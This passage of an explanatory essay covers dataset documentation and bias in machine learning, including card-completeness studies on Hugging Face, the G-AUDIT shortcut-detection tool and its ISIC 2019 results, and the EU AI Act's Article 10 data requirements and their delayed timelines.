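Hugging Face gives everyone who uploads a dataset a template for a "dataset card". Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 58% had a file for the card, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had any documentation in their card. The documented datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

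Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads. A well-funded team is likely to produce both a popular dataset and a fuller card, so this difference doesn't show that good documentation attracts users. Even in the popular datasets' cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the general description and 33.6% for the structure of the files.

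*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the contents of 321 dataset cards. Only 17% had full or partial information on how the makers created the dataset, 18% on who produced the source material, and 9% on considerations for use. A user can't learn these things by opening the file. The best-documented part was the general description, at 68%, which a user could have worked out from the file itself.

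Both studies are about three years old. A newer one suggests that model makers aren't much more forthcoming about unsuitable uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) reported on 100 Hugging Face model cards, which describe trained models instead of datasets. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, but only about 60% mentioned uses outside its intended scope.

Missing documentation can make it impossible to assess a dataset's bias. *State of abdominal CT datasets* rated collections of medical scans for seven kinds of bias and recorded "not available" wherever the makers had written too little to judge. Studies of finished products have similar gaps. According to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, a team led by Shannon Walston at Osaka Metropolitan University found 545 studies that tested commercial AI for radiology, but only 77 gave patients' demographic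 details and results for subgroups.

### Whether documentation changes decisions

In 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues studied why dataset documentation is often thin. They interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet about their own datasets. Most existing documentation there was improvised. The practitioners found it hard to guess what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they didn't connect the questions with fairness or harm, although concern about harm was a main reason for inventing datasheets. They wanted documentation to fit into their usual tools and be automated where possible.

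Gebru and colleagues ruled out automation because they wanted makers to think about their choices while they could still change them. Automatically counting rows or missing values seems harmless, though, and would leave people more time for the questions about purpose. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) goes further and describes a way to extract information such as recommended uses from what a dataset's makers have written. This could help users who face a long technical paper, but it can't recover a decision that the makers never mentioned, and it doesn't make them reconsider their choices.

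The best evidence about how readers use datasheets comes from an experiment Karen Boyd published in 2021. She asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked on a problem with a dataset she had deliberately made ethically troublesome. The 11 who received a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. So datasheets can help people notice problems, but the study was small, the task was artificial, and people who notice a problem may still use a convenient dataset.

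Evidence from actual products is weaker. Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying out datasheets internally, and that academics released datasets with them. This shows people were willing to write datasheets, but not that anyone chose a different dataset, corrected a label or cancelled a product after reading one. The continued popularity of UCI Adult, whose problems researchers have described in detail, suggests that a published warning often doesn't stop people from using a dataset.

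### Tools that search for shortcuts

People can also look for some biases directly in the data. To check for sampling bias, they can compare the dataset with the target population, column by column. This works only if they have a good estimate of that population. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* adds a check for unwanted patterns within a dataset. For example, the mix of diagnoses may well differ between young and old patients, but the mix of machines that scanned their samples shouldn't.

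Other tools detect *shortcuts*, clues that predict the label in one dataset but not elsewhere. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of cancer, and its staff often included a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. The other was a general clinic that used a different camera and saw far fewer cancers. A model trained on these photographs could learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on pictures patients take with their phones. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports a related mistake in an actual model, which produced 40% more false positives when doctors had drawn markings on the skin.

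Both articles are about G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026. G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph.

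*Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. Its basis is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose each clinic supplies 500 photographs, and that 60% of the specialist clinic's show cancer, compared with 10% of the general clinic's. Without knowing the clinic, the uncertainty about a photograph's label is 0.93 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.21 bits. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.)

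*Detectability* measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text itself. The researchers train a model on part of the dataset to predict the attribute, apply it to the rest, and repeat this until every case has a prediction. They calculate the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. Both scores matter, because a model can't use the difference between two clinics if it can't tell their photographs apart.

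Disease can distort the second score. If cancer is more common in older patients, a program might guess a patient's age from the cancer, which would make age look more visible in the skin than it is. The researchers therefore train separate models on malignant and benign cases. They don't do this when the label is a judgement that depends on the data, such as annotators' ratings of a doctor's notes, because splitting the cases by label could create a connection that isn't there.

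The researchers tried G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most concerning attributes describe the pictures rather than the patients. The researchers had resized every photograph to the same format, but a program could still infer the original size, probably because that size depended on the camera or the clinic. An audit that looked only at age, sex and skin colour would have missed this.

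G-AUDIT also works on text. The researchers tested it on 5,201 passages from medical records, where the task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients. In two of three versions of the task, the doctor's speciality had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on the speciality could still treat people differently by race and sex.

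Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a shortcut could do by adding an artificial mark to the skin photographs, controlling how closely it matched the label, and training a model on the result. They then reversed the relationship in the test photographs. When the mark's utility was at the levels they had found in the real attributes, the chance that the model ranked a random malignant case above a random benign one fell by about 20 percentage points. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the relationship was completely reversed.

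G-AUDIT's scores can't show which kind of bias a dataset has. Utility depends on the recorded label, so if 50% of men and 30% of women are marked "suitable", gender gets the same utility whether the recruiter was prejudiced or accurate. The tool would also miss Cole's mistakes about women. Those mistakes cancelled out, and Cole marked equal shares of women and men as suitable, so gender would have zero utility. For the same reason, the score of 0.000 for skin colour doesn't mean that ISIC 2019 has enough pictures of dark skin or that their labels are as accurate as those for other pictures.

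A tool like this also depends on documentation, because it can test only the attributes someone has recorded. G-AUDIT could score rulers directly if the dataset had a column for them. Without one, it might still flag the clinic or the image size, and a person looking at the photographs could then spot the rulers. Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts have to interpret the results, since an attribute with two high scores may be a real sign of disease.

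### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for data in "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the hiring company would have to follow Article 10 if it sold or used its model in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Several of its requirements correspond to entries in the hiring table. It requires developers to have suitable practices covering the origin of their data, the original purpose of collection if the data are personal, labelling, and any assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The requirement on assumptions is closer to the question of construct and proxy than anything in a datasheet.

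Developers must also examine the data for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in predictive policing. One of the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, states that biases can be inherent in datasets, especially historical ones. The Act doesn't define how unjust a period must have been for accurate records from it to count as biased.

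The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The short summary above the official text omits those qualifications, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is. Because the requirements depend on purpose, the same records could satisfy the article for one system and not for another, which fits the relational view of bias.

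A developer needs to know people's ethnicity to test for bias across ethnic groups, but data protection law restricts the use of this information. A new provision, *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, education, credit and policing, as the National Law Review explains, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

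One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, counts only one finished standard for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management. No official standard yet defines how representative a dataset must be to count as "sufficiently representative".

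The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for the authorities. One of its annexes requires "datasheets" that describe where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how people labelled them. The public has no general right to see this documentation.

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the Commission's template, developers name their large public datasets, describe other sources, including user data and text from other models, and list the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top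 10% by amount of content. Readers can learn where text came from, but not whose writing the filters removed or how people rated the model's answers.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover sources, types of labels, collection dates, cleaning, any use of synthetic data, copyright and personal information. The law does not specifically require information about bias, representativeness or groups missing from the data, so a developer could comply fully without giving readers enough information to judge sampling, label or historical bias.

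### What a record leaves out

People can document only what they know. The first recruiter probably didn't think she was harder on women, so a box for "known biases" would have stayed empty. The second recruiter's marks revealed the pattern because somebody decided to collect them. A template can prompt people to make such checks, but they still have to do the work.

Dataset makers may also prefer not to write down what they know. Gebru and colleagues admit that writing a datasheet takes time and can expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal confidential information. A company that fears a discrimination claim has a reason to describe its labels vaguely. Outsiders can catch some false or missing entries, as provenance audits have done with licences, but they can't easily check an account of a conversation between a manager and an annotator.

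Dataset makers also can't foresee every use, so a list of tasks to avoid will always be incomplete, and a use that isn't on it may still be a bad one. Sometimes the information needed to warn people doesn't exist. A collection of scraped web pages rarely includes each author's age or ethnic group, although figures for the whole group may be available. Gebru and colleagues give the example of emails from the energy company Enron, for which there are demographic totals for the workforce but no details for each employee.

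The hardest thing to document is a construct that nobody has measured. The hiring record can list the recruiter's mark as a proxy for "ability to do the job", but nothing in the table shows whether applicant B would have done the job well. To find out, the company would have to employ her or at least give her a fair trial of the work. Until then, the accurate entry for her ability is "not measured". This is more useful to the next developer than a blank, which could also mean that nobody thought to ask.
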